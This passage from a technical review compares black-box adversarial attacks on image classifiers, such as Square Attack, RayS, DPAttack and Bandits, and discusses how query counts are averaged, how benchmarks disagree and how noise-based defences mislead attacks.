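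Assuming a flat boundary gives one reason why gradient estimation gets closer than a search along arcs in the long run. With Q probes and the best possible step after each estimate, an attack could reach a distance of about 1.25D√(d/Q). A search along arcs reaches D√(cd/Q) if each direction takes c queries. Estimation therefore gets closer when c is above 1.6, and a binary search along an arc takes more queries than that. This calculation does not explain SurFree's early lead, which may come from moving after each direction, while HopSkipJump uses a whole batch of probes at a distant boundary point before its first move.

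With a fixed ℓ∞ budget, search has a large advantage in untargeted attacks. Liu and colleagues attacked a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with ε = 0.05 and 200 images. Their own attack, DPAttack, also searches over signs:

| Queries allowed | HopSkipJump | RayS | ADBA | DPAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6.0% | 16.5% | 22.5% | 55.0% |
| 200 | 17.5% | 51.0% | 71.0% | 75.0% |
| 1,000 | 20.5% | 89.5% | 93.5% | 97.5% |
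| 5,000 | 21.0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The size of HopSkipJump's deficit is uncertain. Its success rate barely rose after 200 queries, and it fell from 20.0% with 300 queries to 16.5% with 400. Continuing a run cannot reduce the number of images it succeeds on, so these were probably separate runs, and something other than the query limit may have limited the attack's success.

The norm probably matters more than whether the budget is fixed. RayS also shrinks a distance, but it measures it in ℓ∞ and uses directions that suit that norm. An image that RayS changes by 0.05 everywhere has an ℓ2 distance of up to 19.4, worse than every 10,000-query result in the earlier table. But Liu and colleagues report that DPAttack also beat attacks such as SurFree and CGBA under ℓ2 limits, so sign search is useful beyond ℓ∞.

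#### The starting point in targeted attacks

In targeted attacks, RayS can lose even in ℓ∞. Yuan, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *GuidedRay*, compared attacks on 1,000 images per dataset, with ε = 0.03 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and a very large ε of 0.2 for ImageNet. Bounce, like HopSkipJump, estimates the normal. The success rates after 5,000 queries were:

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
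|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 51.8% | 16.6% | 35.5% |
| Bounce | 69.5% | 26.1% | 29.0% |
| RayS | 38.9% | 3.0% | 0% |
| GuidedRay | 81.0% | 30.4% | 40.2% |

The comparison was unfair to RayS, which started with all signs positive, while the other attacks received an image of the target class. GuidedRay uses the same search as RayS but chooses its first direction from that target-class image. It rotates, crops, recolours or adds noise to the image, takes the signs of the difference between the result and the image being attacked, and tests that direction with one query. If the test fails, it tries another altered version.

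Such a start is hard to find because keeping only the signs of the differences discards their sizes. On ImageNet, the sign direction towards an image of the target class reached that class in only 10.1% of cases, compared with 0.5% when the image came from another class. Giving GuidedRay 30 target images instead of one raised its ImageNet success rate from 40.2% to 77.4%. The weak results for RayS are therefore due more to its starting direction than to its search method.

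DPAttack applies the same lesson to untargeted attacks. Without making a query, it generates noise with the same mix of frequencies as the original image and uses the signs of that noise as its first direction. On a ResNet-50, the median ℓ∞ distance to the boundary was 0.069 in this direction and 0.339 in ADBA's starting direction. DPAttack then flips runs of equal signs together, whereas RayS and ADBA divide the list of signs at fixed places.

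The starting direction has to suit the search method. On an adversarially trained WideResNet-50, ADBA's search succeeded on 45.0% of images within 500 queries when it started with all signs positive, but on only 37.0% when it used DPAttack's starting direction. Using both DPAttack's starting direction and its search raised the rate to 50.5%.

Against four commercial image-labelling services, with ε = 0.05, DPAttack succeeded on 75% to 100% of images, using about 20 queries on average, while ADBA succeeded on 33% to 83%. DPAttack is the strongest candidate of the attacks compared here for an untargeted ℓ∞ test without surrogates. ADBA or RayS can serve as a simpler check.

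Using a surrogate model can change which attack performs best. In Zheng and colleagues' benchmark, CISA, which estimates gradients with help from a surrogate, had the highest success rate and the lowest average number of queries of the decision-based attacks. This held for targeted and untargeted attacks on a ResNet-50 in both ℓ2 and ℓ∞. RayS was the best of the random searches. The benchmark did not include GuidedRay or DPAttack.

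### When the reply includes a few scores

Top-k replies mainly hamper targeted attacks, because the target class's score is usually missing from the list at the start. Ilyas and colleagues solved this by starting from an image of the target class and gradually reducing its distance to the original image, using estimated gradients to keep the target in the list. Suya and colleagues adapted Square Attack in the same way. The earlier rule for when to reduce the distance worked badly with Square Attack, so they replaced it with a threshold that halves after ten failed attempts in a row.

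The comparison gave each attack up to 100,000 queries and only the top class's score. The adapted Square Attack succeeded on over 30% of images and clearly beat the older attack as the number of queries grew. SignFlip, a random search that uses only the label, still did better through most of the run.

Near a boundary where two classes hold almost all the probability, the top score shows how far each probe has moved across it. An attack that estimates the normal could then use the size of each slope as well as its sign, which would raise the cosine from 0.8√(B/d) to √(B/d) and require about 36% fewer probes for the same accuracy. Suya and colleagues also suggest adding scores to label-only attacks, but they found in their first attempts that this is not straightforward. Until someone develops a good way to combine the two, an evaluator with top-k scores should also run a label-only attack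 for any targeted test.

### When some answers cost more than others

Most papers count every query equally. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023) argue in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* that this is the wrong measure for security filters. If a filter labels an upload as forbidden, the service may slow down or suspend the account, while an upload with an allowed label attracts no attention. The attacker therefore pays more for queries that return the forbidden label. If such a query costs c times as much as an allowed one, the total cost is

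allowed queries + c × forbidden queries.

If attacks are compared by how many of their queries return the forbidden label, an untargeted score-based attack that starts from a forbidden image does badly, because every query before its first success returns that label. HopSkipJump gets the forbidden label on about half of its probes, and RayS gets it every time it rejects a sign flip.

An attacker can make fewer forbidden queries by making more allowed ones. In the halving example, three of the seven queries were forbidden because they returned the original label. To reach the same precision with at most one forbidden query, the attacker could start at the mislabelled end and move inwards in steps of 0.00625. This would take about 64 queries on average, so it is better than halving only if c is above about 24. Allowing two forbidden queries reduces the worst case from 127 queries to 16, because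 the attacker can take large steps until the first forbidden query and small ones after it.

The same trade is possible when estimating a normal. Suppose the attacker probes from slightly inside the allowed region, so that only 10% of the answers are forbidden instead of 50%. On a flat boundary, the attacker then needs about 1.9 times as many probes to reach the same cosine, but gets 63% fewer forbidden answers. If we ignore the queries needed to find such a point, this saves money once a forbidden answer costs about four times as much as an allowed one.

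## Counting queries and comparing the methods

Even when every query costs the same, an average can make the weaker of two attacks look cheaper. Most papers average only over the images on which an attack succeeded, so an attack that fails on the hard images leaves out its worst cases. In this invented example, each attack may send up to 10,000 queries per image:

| Image | Queries, attack A | Queries, attack B |
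|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 50 |
| 2 | 200 | 100 |
| 3 | 300 | 150 |
| 4 | Fails | 1,500 |
| 5 | Fails | 3,200 |

Attack B needs half as many queries as A on the first three images, and it also succeeds on the two where A fails. Yet A averages 200 queries per success, and B averages 1,000.

### Fairer averages

Averaging only over the images that both attacks solve removes this bias and gives 200 queries for A and 100 for B. But it also excludes the hard images from the comparison. Adding a weak third attack excludes even more images, because the average then covers only those that all three solve.

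Counting each failure as the full budget keeps every image in the average. A then averages (100 + 200 + 300 + 2 × 10,000) / 5 = 4,120 queries, and B still averages 1,000. These averages depend on the budget. With a limit of 500 queries, they would be 320 for A and 260 for B.

A curve of the success rate against the number of queries gives the most information. After 100 queries, A has solved 20% of the images and B 40%. After 300 queries both have solved 60%, and from then on only B improves. If S(q) is the share of images solved within q queries and Q is the budget, the average that charges failures in full is the area above this curve:

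average = (1 − S(0)) + (1 − S(1)) + … + (1 − S(Q − 1)).

Two attacks can have very different curves of success rate against queries but the same area above them, and so the same average query count. If failures count as the full budget of 10,000 queries, an attack that solves 90% of images almost immediately and never solves the rest averages about 1,000. An attack that takes exactly 1,000 queries on every image has the same average. The first is better for an attacker who needs any one success, but an evaluator looking for every weakness would prefer the second.

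To compare how hard different networks are to attack, Zheng and colleagues divide the average number of queries over successful attacks by the success rate. This doesn't remove the bias, since it gives 333 for A and 1,000 for B. The number of queries needed per adversarial example is the total sent, including those from failed attacks, divided by the number of successes. That gives about 6,870 for A and 1,000 for B.

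### How many queries are in an iteration?

Some papers limit iterations instead of queries, and an iteration can mean anything from one query to several hundred. For example, *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2020) runs NES and SPSA with 100 pairs of opposite probes, which take 200 queries per iteration. It also tests NATTACK, which learns a distribution of promising perturbations and draws 100 samples from it each time. With a limit of 10,000 queries, the attacks get very different numbers of iterations:

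| Attack | Queries per iteration | Iterations within 10,000 queries |
|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | 1 | 10,000 |
| SimBA | 1.4–1.5 on average | About 6,900 |
| Bandits | 2 | 5,000 |
| NATTACK, 100 samples | 100 | 100 |
| NES or SPSA, 100 pairs | 200 | 50 |

These figures leave out any separate check on whether the attack has succeeded. NES probes points around the current image, so finding the label of the image itself takes one more query. The extra query hardly matters with 200 probes per iteration, but checking at every iteration would increase the number of queries Bandits makes by half.

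Tariolle and Yger limited the attacks to 10,000 iterations, which let SimBA send 14,000 to 15,000 queries per image, compared with 10,000 for Square Attack. SimBA still had a lower success rate than Square Attack on all five networks.

Published query counts may also be too low for attacks on commercial cloud services. *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* (2025) notes that papers report success rates above 95% with fewer than 1,000 queries, but argues that common mistakes in those papers exaggerate how efficient the attacks would be against such services.

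### Square Attack's lead in 2020

When Andriushchenko and colleagues introduced Square Attack, they compared it with the leading score-based attacks that used no surrogate. All the attacks were untargeted, with 1,000 ImageNet images, an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05 and up to 10,000 queries per image. The averages and medians cover successes only:

| Attack | ResNet-50 failures | Average queries | Median queries | Inception-v3 failures | Average queries | Median queries |
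|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bandits | 1.4% | 727 | 136 | 3.4% | 957 | 218 |
| Evolution strategy, continuous | 0.0% | 270 | 143 | 0.8% | 630 | 259 |
| Evolution strategy, discrete | 1.2% | 417 | 20 | 2.3% | 424 | 20 |
| SignHunter | 0.1% | 129 | 39 | 1.0% | 471 | 95 |
| Square Attack | 0.0% | 73 | 11 | 0.3% | 197 | 24 |

With so few failures, the bias in the averages is small. Square Attack needed about a tenth as many queries as Bandits on ResNet-50 and a little over half as many as SignHunter. The two evolution strategies, which breed and select perturbations, show why a paper should report more than one number. On ResNet-50, the discrete version had a much lower median than the other but a higher average, because it needed few queries for most images and very many for a few.

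The ℓ2 results, with a budget of 5, show the bias in a real experiment. On Inception-v3, SimBA-DCT appears to need the fewest queries, but it failed on more than a third of the images. The last column charges each failure 10,000 queries, a calculation from the published rates:

| Attack | Failures | Average over own successes | Average with failures charged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandits | 9.8% | 1,486 | 2,320 |
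| SimBA-DCT | 35.5% | 651 | 3,970 |
| Square Attack | 7.1% | 1,100 | 1,730 |

Andriushchenko and colleagues noticed the problem and recalculated the averages using only the images on which all three attacks succeeded. SimBA-DCT's average barely changed, at 647 queries, but Square Attack's fell from 1,100 to 352.

The last column somewhat overstates SimBA-DCT's query use. At its usual step size, the attack uses up the ℓ2 budget after about 1,000 queries, so a failed run may stop there. The number recorded for that run is then a penalty for failing, not a count of the queries it sent. A larger query limit wouldn't help such a run, though a smaller step size might.

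Square Attack's inventors produced these results, running most of the competing attacks with the published code and suggested settings. All three networks were convolutional. Square Attack's lead in ℓ∞ is too large for small differences in tuning to explain, but the comparison needed independent replication.

### An independent benchmark

BlackboxBench, by Zheng and colleagues, covers 29 query attacks published between 2017 and 2023, of which 16 use scores and 13 use only labels. The test images were the 10,000 in CIFAR-10's test set and 1,000 ImageNet photographs, one from each class. Untargeted attacks could send up to 10,000 queries per image and targeted ones up to 100,000. On ImageNet, the perturbation budget was 0.03 in ℓ∞ or 3 in ℓ2. For targeted attacks, the target was the class in the middle of the network's ranking, so the results may not match those of papers that choose targets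 at random.

Against a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, Square Attack was the best random-search attack and SignHunter the best gradient-estimation attack. Attacks that also used surrogate models did better than both groups, with MCG first and P-RGF close behind. Zheng and colleagues repeated the tests on five random selections of 1,000 images and found the same order.

This ranking may understate the gap between gradient estimation and local search, because it counts SignHunter as gradient estimation even though SignHunter works much like a local search. Without SignHunter, the natural representative of gradient estimation in ℓ∞ would be Bandits, which was far behind Square Attack in 2020.

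The ranking changes on smaller images. The table gives the average number of queries per successful attack on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-50, from the BlackboxBench leaderboard. The norms and goals are inferred from which attacks appear in each list and how large the query counts are. PPBA is a random search over low-frequency patterns.

| Attack | ℓ∞ untargeted | ℓ∞ targeted | ℓ2 untargeted | ℓ2 targeted |
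|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPBA | 65 | 490 | 323 | 2,076 |
| Square Attack | 79 | 605 | 586 | 3,123 |
| SimBA | – | – | 427 | 2,988 |
| SignHunter | 152 | 857 | – | – |
| Bandits | 156 | 1,098 | 540 | 3,098 |
| NES | 395 | 2,436 | 685 | 2,989 |

Success rates in the first three columns were all at least 97.8%, so their average query counts are reasonably comparable. On CIFAR-10, PPBA beat Square Attack in every setting, although Square Attack led on ImageNet. In ℓ∞, both still needed fewer queries than the gradient estimators, but Square Attack's advantage over Bandits was about twofold rather than tenfold. Estimating a gradient takes far fewer probes on CIFAR-10's small images.

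In untargeted ℓ2 attacks, SimBA and Bandits both beat Square Attack, the reverse of the ImageNet result. The targeted ℓ2 results are harder to rank because the success rates differed: 83.4% for SimBA, 91.4% for Bandits, 91.8% for Square Attack, 92.8% for PPBA and 94.1% for NP-attack, which Zheng and colleagues class as gradient estimation. Bandits and Square Attack used almost the same number of queries, while NP-attack averaged 2,398. On these figures, neither local search nor gradient estimation is clearly better for targeted ℓ2 attacks.

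On the same leaderboard, the ranking of label-only attacks depends on the norm. In untargeted ℓ∞ attacks on this network, the random searches SignFlip and RayS averaged 203 and 512 queries, while the surrogate-guided CISA averaged 1,033. In ℓ2, CISA was the best, with 256. All of these attacks succeeded on every image. CISA therefore isn't the best choice for every label-only test, despite its overall lead on ImageNet.

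The leaderboard contains errors, so small differences on it deserve little trust. It lists identical ResNet-50 figures for GeoDA, another label-only attack, in the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 tests, which should be separate. It also lists an average of 126,788 queries for one targeted attack, although the limit was 100,000.

#### What the surrogate contributes

MCG averaged 38 queries in the untargeted ℓ∞ test on CIFAR-10, about half of Square Attack's 79. The other surrogate-guided attacks averaged more than Square Attack, including P-RGF with 244 and CG-Attack with 178. The median for MCG, P-RGF and CG-Attack was a single query, because the perturbation they prepared in advance worked at once on most images. Their averages are higher because the remaining images took more queries.

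A median of one also means that most of the successful attacks did not use replies from the target. *TransferBench* (2025) tested attacks that combine several surrogates, in 17 settings on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and found that refining them with queries brought little or no benefit. Queries can still help, since a full search can solve images on which the surrogates fail. But an evaluator should report separately how many images were solved on the first attempt, because a low average may reflect the surrogates more than the search.

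### Why did Bandits do so badly in 2026?

In Tariolle and Yger's experiments, Bandits succeeded on 25% of images against ResNet-50, 28% against ViT-B/16, 37% against ResNet-18, 47% against AlexNet and 49% against VGG-16. In the 2020 comparison, it succeeded on 98.6% of images against a ResNet-50. Each of the newer rates comes from 100 images, so its margin of error is about ten percentage points, far too small to explain the gap.

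The perturbation budget was smaller, 8/255 (about 0.031) instead of 0.05, which must have made the attack harder. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Zheng and colleagues used a nearly identical budget of 0.03 on an ImageNet ResNet-50 and found that almost all the score-based attacks reached high success rates within 10,000 queries.

Bandits was limited to 5,000 iterations and the other two attacks to 10,000, but this difference may not be another cause. Tariolle and Yger count one query per iteration for Bandits, while the published algorithm uses two. If their code followed the published algorithm, Bandits was allowed the usual 10,000 queries, as in 2020, and their count is half the true number.

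The reported averages suggest that more iterations would have helped little. Over all five networks, 37.2% of runs succeeded, and the average was 3,254 iterations, counting each failure as 5,000. The failures contribute 0.628 × 5,000 = 3,140 to that average. The successes contribute the other 114, so they took only about 114 / 0.372 = 306 iterations on average. Since successful runs usually finished well before the 5,000-iteration limit, the failed runs had probably stopped making progress.

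Poor settings or a fault in the code are therefore the most likely main cause of the low success rates, though no one has confirmed this by rerunning the experiment. Bandits is sensitive to its settings, and it failed on more than half the images for AlexNet, where Square Attack never failed, which is a strong sign of such a problem. The low success rates are weak evidence against gradient estimation in general.

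Bandits' average of 3,254 iterations is also misleading beside SimBA's 5,426. Bandits appears to need fewer iterations, although it succeeded on only 37% of images and SimBA on 67%, because each failure added 10,000 iterations to SimBA's total and only 5,000 to Bandits'. At 10,000 per failure, Bandits would have averaged about 6,400. According to one caption in the paper, every failure counted as 10,000, but that can't be right, because the failures alone would then have raised the Bandits average to 6,280.

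The two studies also disagree about how hard ResNet-50 is to attack. Zheng and colleagues found it one of the easiest networks, while Tariolle and Yger found it the hardest for all three methods. The networks in the 2026 study came from the torchvision library, which offers ResNet-50 weights from two training recipes. A difference in training could explain the disagreement, so comparisons between papers should use the same weights as well as the same architecture.

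### Targeted attacks, transformers and robust networks

Giuseppe Ughi, Vinayak Abrol and Jared Tanner compared four existing derivative-free methods for targeted ℓ∞ attacks with a new one of their own, measuring success rates at a given number of queries. Methods that searched only the corners of the permitted cube did particularly well on networks without structural defences. The new method did better when the perturbation budget ε was especially small. It is based on BOBYQA, an algorithm that fits a simple curved surface to earlier query results and uses it to choose the next input. These results support corner search as the default for targeted ℓ∞ tests. The new method may be a better choice when ε is very small, but the evidence for that comes from its inventors.

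There is less evidence on transformers. Zheng and colleagues found that the transformer ViT-B/16 and the modern convolutional network ConvNeXt-T were harder to attack than ResNet-50 and VGG-19 with most methods. They attribute this to smoother decision boundaries, citing two-dimensional slices through a few images. This explanation is tentative because such slices show only a tiny part of a 150,528-dimensional space. Their measure of difficulty also leaves out the queries spent on failed attacks.

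Moving from convolutional networks to a transformer seems to change the ranking of the attacks less than it changes the difficulty of attacking the model. In Tariolle and Yger's tests on ViT-B/16, Square Attack came first, SimBA second and Bandits third, the same order as on each convolutional network. The problems with the Bandits runs make Bandits' rank uncertain, but these results give no reason to replace Square Attack when the target is a transformer.

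Average query counts that include only successful attacks can be especially misleading on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network. In the BlackboxBench leaderboard's untargeted ℓ∞ test on such a network, NES averages 712 queries and Square Attack 1,085, but NES succeeded on only 21.8% of images, compared with 53.4% for Square Attack. Counting each failure as 10,000 queries raises the averages to about 7,970 for NES and 5,240 for Square Attack. By this measure, PPBA and SignHunter average slightly fewer queries than Square Attack, about 4,580 and 4,830.

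On the same leaderboard, RayS has a success rate of 79% against this network, although it uses only labels. Either the score-based attacks used their extra information poorly, or the two tests had different limits. In *RobustBlack*, Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) argue more generally that the conclusions of earlier benchmarks do not hold against stronger defended models. This is a reason to test such models with several attacks instead of relying on a ranking from undefended networks.

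### Choosing a method for a particular test

The table combines these comparisons with the label-only results from the previous section. The budgets come from the experiments behind each choice. Evidence is marked "good" if independent studies agree, and "thin" if it rests on a single study or on results too close to separate.

| Norm | Goal | Output | Query budget | Better-supported method | Evidence |
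|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | Untargeted | All scores | 10,000 | Local search: Square Attack, or PPBA on small images | Good |
| ℓ∞ | Targeted | All scores | 100,000 | Local search: Square Attack or PPBA | Moderate; very small ε may favour BOBYQA |
| ℓ2 | Untargeted | All scores | 10,000 | Local search: Square Attack on ImageNet, PPBA on CIFAR-10 | Moderate; the order changes with image size |
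| ℓ2 | Targeted | All scores | 100,000 | No clear winner | Thin |
| ℓ∞ | Untargeted | Label only | 1,000–10,000 | Local search over signs: DPAttack or RayS | Good for sign search; thin for DPAttack's lead |
| ℓ∞ | Targeted | Label only | 5,000 | Local search over signs from a target-class image: GuidedRay | Thin |
| ℓ2 | Either | Label only | 10,000–20,000 | Gradient estimation over fewer directions | Moderate |
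| ℓ∞ | Targeted | Top-k scores | 100,000 | Label-only local search: SignFlip | Thin |
| Either | Untargeted | All scores, with a similar surrogate | 10,000 | Surrogate first, then a query attack on the remaining images | Moderate; thin for dissimilar surrogates |

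## When a failed attack does not mean a robust model

Even the attack with the best evidence behind it for a given test can fail on a model that is easy to fool. It may have run out of queries, or it may have searched in a useless direction because the model's outputs were misleading. Gradient masking makes outputs misleading in this way, and some defences use it on purpose.

### Small probes and large steps

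Suppose d is how far the attacker has moved in one direction, and the objective is

L(d) = 0.1 − d + 0.01 sin(500d).

The objective falls steadily as d increases, apart from a fine ripple. At d = 0 the ripple is so steep that the exact slope is +4, which would send a white-box attack the wrong way. A gradient estimate with a probe size of 0.001 has the same problem, with a slope of 3.8. A probe size of 0.05 gives −1.03, close to the overall trend. A local search doesn't need a slope, and by trying a step of 0.2 it lowers the objective to −0.105, where the label is wrong.

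Gradients can also vanish. Croce and Hein describe a CIFAR-10 classifier with logits so large that the gradient of the cross-entropy was zero in almost every input coordinate. Dividing all the logits by a constant didn't change any predicted label, but it made the same white-box attack far more effective.

### Six results for one model

Andriushchenko and colleagues attacked an MNIST classifier that its developers had trained to resist ℓ∞ changes. They used ℓ2 budgets instead, and gave each black-box attack 10,000 queries per image. PGD is projected gradient descent with exact gradients. The table shows the accuracy that remained, so lower figures mean stronger attacks:

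| Attack | ε = 2.0 | ε = 2.5 | ε = 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | 16.7% | 2.4% | 0.6% |
| Bandits | 80.1% | 32.4% | 12.5% |
| PGD, 100 restarts | 59.8% | 36.0% | 12.7% |
| PGD, one start | 79.6% | 69.2% | 57.6% |
| SimBA | 87.6% | 75.8% | 58.1% |
| SignHunter | 95.9% | 94.9% | 93.8% |

With ε = 2.5, an evaluator who ran only SignHunter would have reported 94.9% accuracy under attack for a model whose true accuracy under attack is at most 2.4%. Using a local search would not have been enough to avoid this mistake, since Square Attack and SimBA are both local searches and the accuracies measured with them differ by 73 percentage points. Bandits, a gradient estimator, was much more effective than SimBA.

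SignHunter failed because it searches only the corners of an ℓ∞ cube inside the ℓ2 ball, where every pixel changes by ε/√d. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so an ℓ2 budget of 2.5 allows changes of only 2.5/28 = 0.089 per pixel. The model had been trained to withstand changes of up to 0.3 in every pixel. The same ℓ2 budget would also allow an attacker to turn six black pixels white, since √6 is 2.45, and Square Attack can concentrate its changes in this way. SimBA may have had a similar problem, because its usual step of 0.2 per pixel is also below 0.3.

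The smaller cube doesn't explain all of SignHunter's failures. Andriushchenko and colleagues also tested MNIST models trained with clean logit pairing or logit squeezing, this time with an ℓ∞ budget. SignHunter left these models with 62.1% and 65.7% accuracy, respectively, about as much as PGD with one start. PGD with 10,000 restarts left 4.1% and 5.0%, while a single run of Square Attack with up to 20,000 queries left 6.1% and 2.6%.

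### Why AutoAttack includes Square Attack

AutoAttack, a test suite by Croce and Hein, combines attacks because any one of them can fail like this. Two of its white-box attacks are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, and a third searches for the smallest change that causes a misclassification. They added Square Attack because it works on a different principle from PGD, and most papers had relied only on PGD or weaker versions of it. Square Attack also has few settings, and these work well across classifiers and datasets. In Croce and Hein's tests, it beat the white-box attacks on all nine MNIST models.

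Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. In all but two cases, it found a lower accuracy than the original paper reported, and for 13 models the difference was more than ten percentage points. They recommend it as a minimal test for new defences, and don't present it as the strongest possible attack.

In their tests on 43 models, changing the objective lowered average accuracy more than improving the search did. The best ordinary version of PGD left an average accuracy of 54.8% with the cross-entropy and 50.4% with the margin. Keeping the cross-entropy but switching to the self-adjusting version of PGD lowered accuracy only to 54.0%.

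### How noise misleads a search

Some defences add random noise to each reply. Suppose the noise in the objective has a standard deviation of σ, and write μ for the probe size. A two-sided slope estimate divides the difference between two noisy readings by 2μ, so its error is typically

√2σ / 2μ = σ / (μ√2).

For σ = 0.01 and μ = 0.001, the error is about 7, while the slopes in the earlier four-pixel example were between 0.2 and 0.8. A probe ten times as large reduces the error to 0.7 without extra queries. Averaging repeated replies would take 100 times as many queries for the same reduction.

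*Thwarting finite difference adversarial attacks with output randomization* (Khan, Khan and colleagues, 2019) adds noise to the model's output probabilities. Attacks that use the logarithms of these probabilities magnify the noise. If the true class has a probability of 0.9 and its strongest rival 0.05, noise of 0.01 in each becomes noise of about 0.2 in the difference between their logarithms. The defence greatly reduced ZOO's success rate, even when the attacker averaged replies and doubled the number of iterations. The other black-box attack tested also estimated gradients, so the results don't show how well local search would have done. The defence hid adversarial inputs without removing them, since a white-box attack still succeeded when the noise was low, and averaging a fairly small number of replies helped it overcome stronger noise.

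The paper's formula for a safe amount of noise is wrong because it divides by a variance instead of a standard deviation. For a class that leads its only rival by 0.1, the formula gives 0.147 as the most noise that keeps the chance of a changed label to 1%. The actual chance at that noise level is about 32%, and keeping it to 1% would require noise of no more than 0.03.

A local search needs only the sign of a change, but noise can reverse that too. If a step really changes the objective by Δ, the chance that two noisy readings give the wrong sign is

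Φ(−|Δ| / (σ√2)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 0.01, the chance is 47% for a change of 0.001, 24% for 0.01 and 2% for 0.03. Large steps are therefore more reliable, just as large probes are.

Noise can also make a search reject real improvements if it compares each candidate with the lowest score so far, as Square Attack does. If 1,000 candidates all had the same true score, the lowest reading would typically be 0.032 below it. The search would then reject most candidates whose real improvement was smaller than that. An evaluator who owns the model can check for this by turning off the noise and measuring whether the accepted changes lowered the objective.

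### Noise in the input

In *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021) add normally distributed noise to an image before classifying it. The noise can change the predicted label as well as the scores. Noise with a standard deviation of ν = 0.02 reduced a ResNet-50's accuracy on unattacked ImageNet photographs from 74.9% to 73.0%.

They argue that the protection depends on the ratio ν/μ, and their experiments support this, with attacks failing more often as the probes became smaller. On CIFAR-10, NES almost never failed when ν and μ were both 0.01. But attackers can't enlarge their probes indefinitely. On ImageNet, raising μ from 0.01 to 0.05 increased NES's failure rate from 5.1% to 22.8%.

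The theory is less convincing. *Dashed Line Defense* points out that Qin and colleagues prove only upper bounds on the disruption, but a defender needs lower bounds. The bound for local search can also be too loose to be useful. It caps the chance of a wrong decision at 2L₀ν√d/|Δ|, where L₀ is the most the objective can change per unit of ℓ2 distance. For a 224×224 image and ν = 0.02, this is at least 15.5 divided by the length of the step. Even the largest squares that Square Attack usually uses on ImageNet give steps no longer than 8.7, so the bound is above 1.

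The table compares this defence with random logit scaling, which multiplies the logits by a random number. It shows success rates on an ImageNet ResNet-50 with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05 and up to 10,000 queries. The third column of figures is from Qin and colleagues, who tuned the probe size and the number of averaged replies for each attack. The others are from *Random Logit Scaling*, without averaging:

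| Attack | No defence | Input noise | Input noise, tuned attack | Random scaling, up to 10 | Random scaling, up to 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 99.3% | 83.8% | 75.5% | 57.8% | 56.9% |
| ZO-signSGD | 79.2% | 67.6% | 67.0% | 51.8% | 48.5% |
| Bandits | 99.6% | 53.3% | 46.4% | 54.2% | 27.5% |
| Square Attack | 100% | 75.5% | 89.9% | 59.6% | 48.5% |
| SignHunter | 100% | 52.2% | 68.6% | 24.5% | 21.4% |

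NES did better than SignHunter in all four columns with a defence, although one might expect from the slope formula that noise always hurts gradient estimation more than local search. NES averages many probes and then makes a new estimate, so one misleading reply has little lasting effect. SignHunter can keep a wrong flip for a long time, and a single score that is good by chance can make it reject later improvements.

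Averaging also affects the attacks differently. In another ImageNet test with input noise and a fixed limit of 10,000 queries, averaging ten replies per candidate reduced Square Attack's failure rate from 35.3% to 17.1%, while NES's rose slightly, from 76.2% to 78.1%. NES already averages over many directions, so repeating a measurement uses queries that could have tested new ones.

An attacker who averaged unlimited replies from a noisy classifier would know its exact average score and could search without any noise. Qin and colleagues nevertheless conclude that averaging can help attackers only to a limited extent. Their bound supports this because it keeps a noise term however many replies the attacker averages, but that term is an artifact of the proof.

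### Changing the scores but not the labels

#### Random logit scaling

For each query, random logit scaling multiplies the logits by a random number between 0.5 and an upper limit of 10 or 1,000. With a limit of 10, a true margin of 1 could appear as anything from 0.5 to 10. If the multiplier is low, the search keeps a low score that better images may not beat later. With a limit of 1,000, Square Attack's successes took an average of 14 queries, compared with 74 without the defence. The attack probably succeeded on the easy images before a misleadingly low score stopped its progress.

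The defence leaves accuracy unchanged but makes the probabilities less useful. On a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, the higher limit raised the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, from 0.027 to 0.045. The network mislabels 4.5% of the test images, so its calibration error would also be 0.045 if it gave the top class a probability of 1 in every reply. A classifier with 75% accuracy would have a calibration error of 0.25 if it did the same.

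The tests included attackers who knew about the defence and averaged several replies for each image. On the same network with the lower limit, averaging raised Square Attack's success rate from 40% with one reply to 55% with ten and 74% with 100. *Random Logit Scaling* acknowledges that averaging enough replies could cancel out the randomness.

#### Gradient confusion

The defence by Javeri and colleagues always gives the same reply to the same image, so averaging doesn't help. It uses the network's internal gradients to choose altered probabilities whose slope points away from the true one, while keeping the top class the same. With a limit of only 1,000 queries and an ℓ∞ budget, success rates on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 fell as follows:

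| Attack | No defence | Gradient confusion |
|---|---|---|
| Bandits | 98.0% | 28.1% |
| Square Attack | 99.4% | 30.7% |
| SignHunter | 99.0% | 14.5% |

The defence doesn't change accuracy, but each reply takes about 15% longer. The sum of the absolute changes to the probabilities averaged 0.58 on ImageNet, compared with 0.33 for random logit scaling. The 0.58 average is also above the defence's own limit of 0.5, possibly because of the adjustments it makes after optimising the probabilities.

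Javeri and colleagues attribute the protection to the angle between the true gradient and the one the attacker sees. Along the path of Square Attack on ten CIFAR-10 images, this angle averaged 25° to 28°, which seems too small to explain the results. By their formula, an angle of 28° would reverse the sign of the score change for only about 16% of small random steps, and gradient-estimation attacks often succeed with estimates almost perpendicular to the true gradient. The altered scores may trap the attack in ways the angle doesn't measure.

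They also tried two informed attacks on a ViT-B/16. One averaged ten replies, and the other, designed for an earlier defence, changed its search when it stopped making progress. These succeeded on 24.0% and 30.1% of images, compared with 33.8% for ordinary Square Attack. The fairest worst-case figure from these tests is therefore 33.8%, though an attack designed for this defence might do better.

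#### Dashed Line Defense

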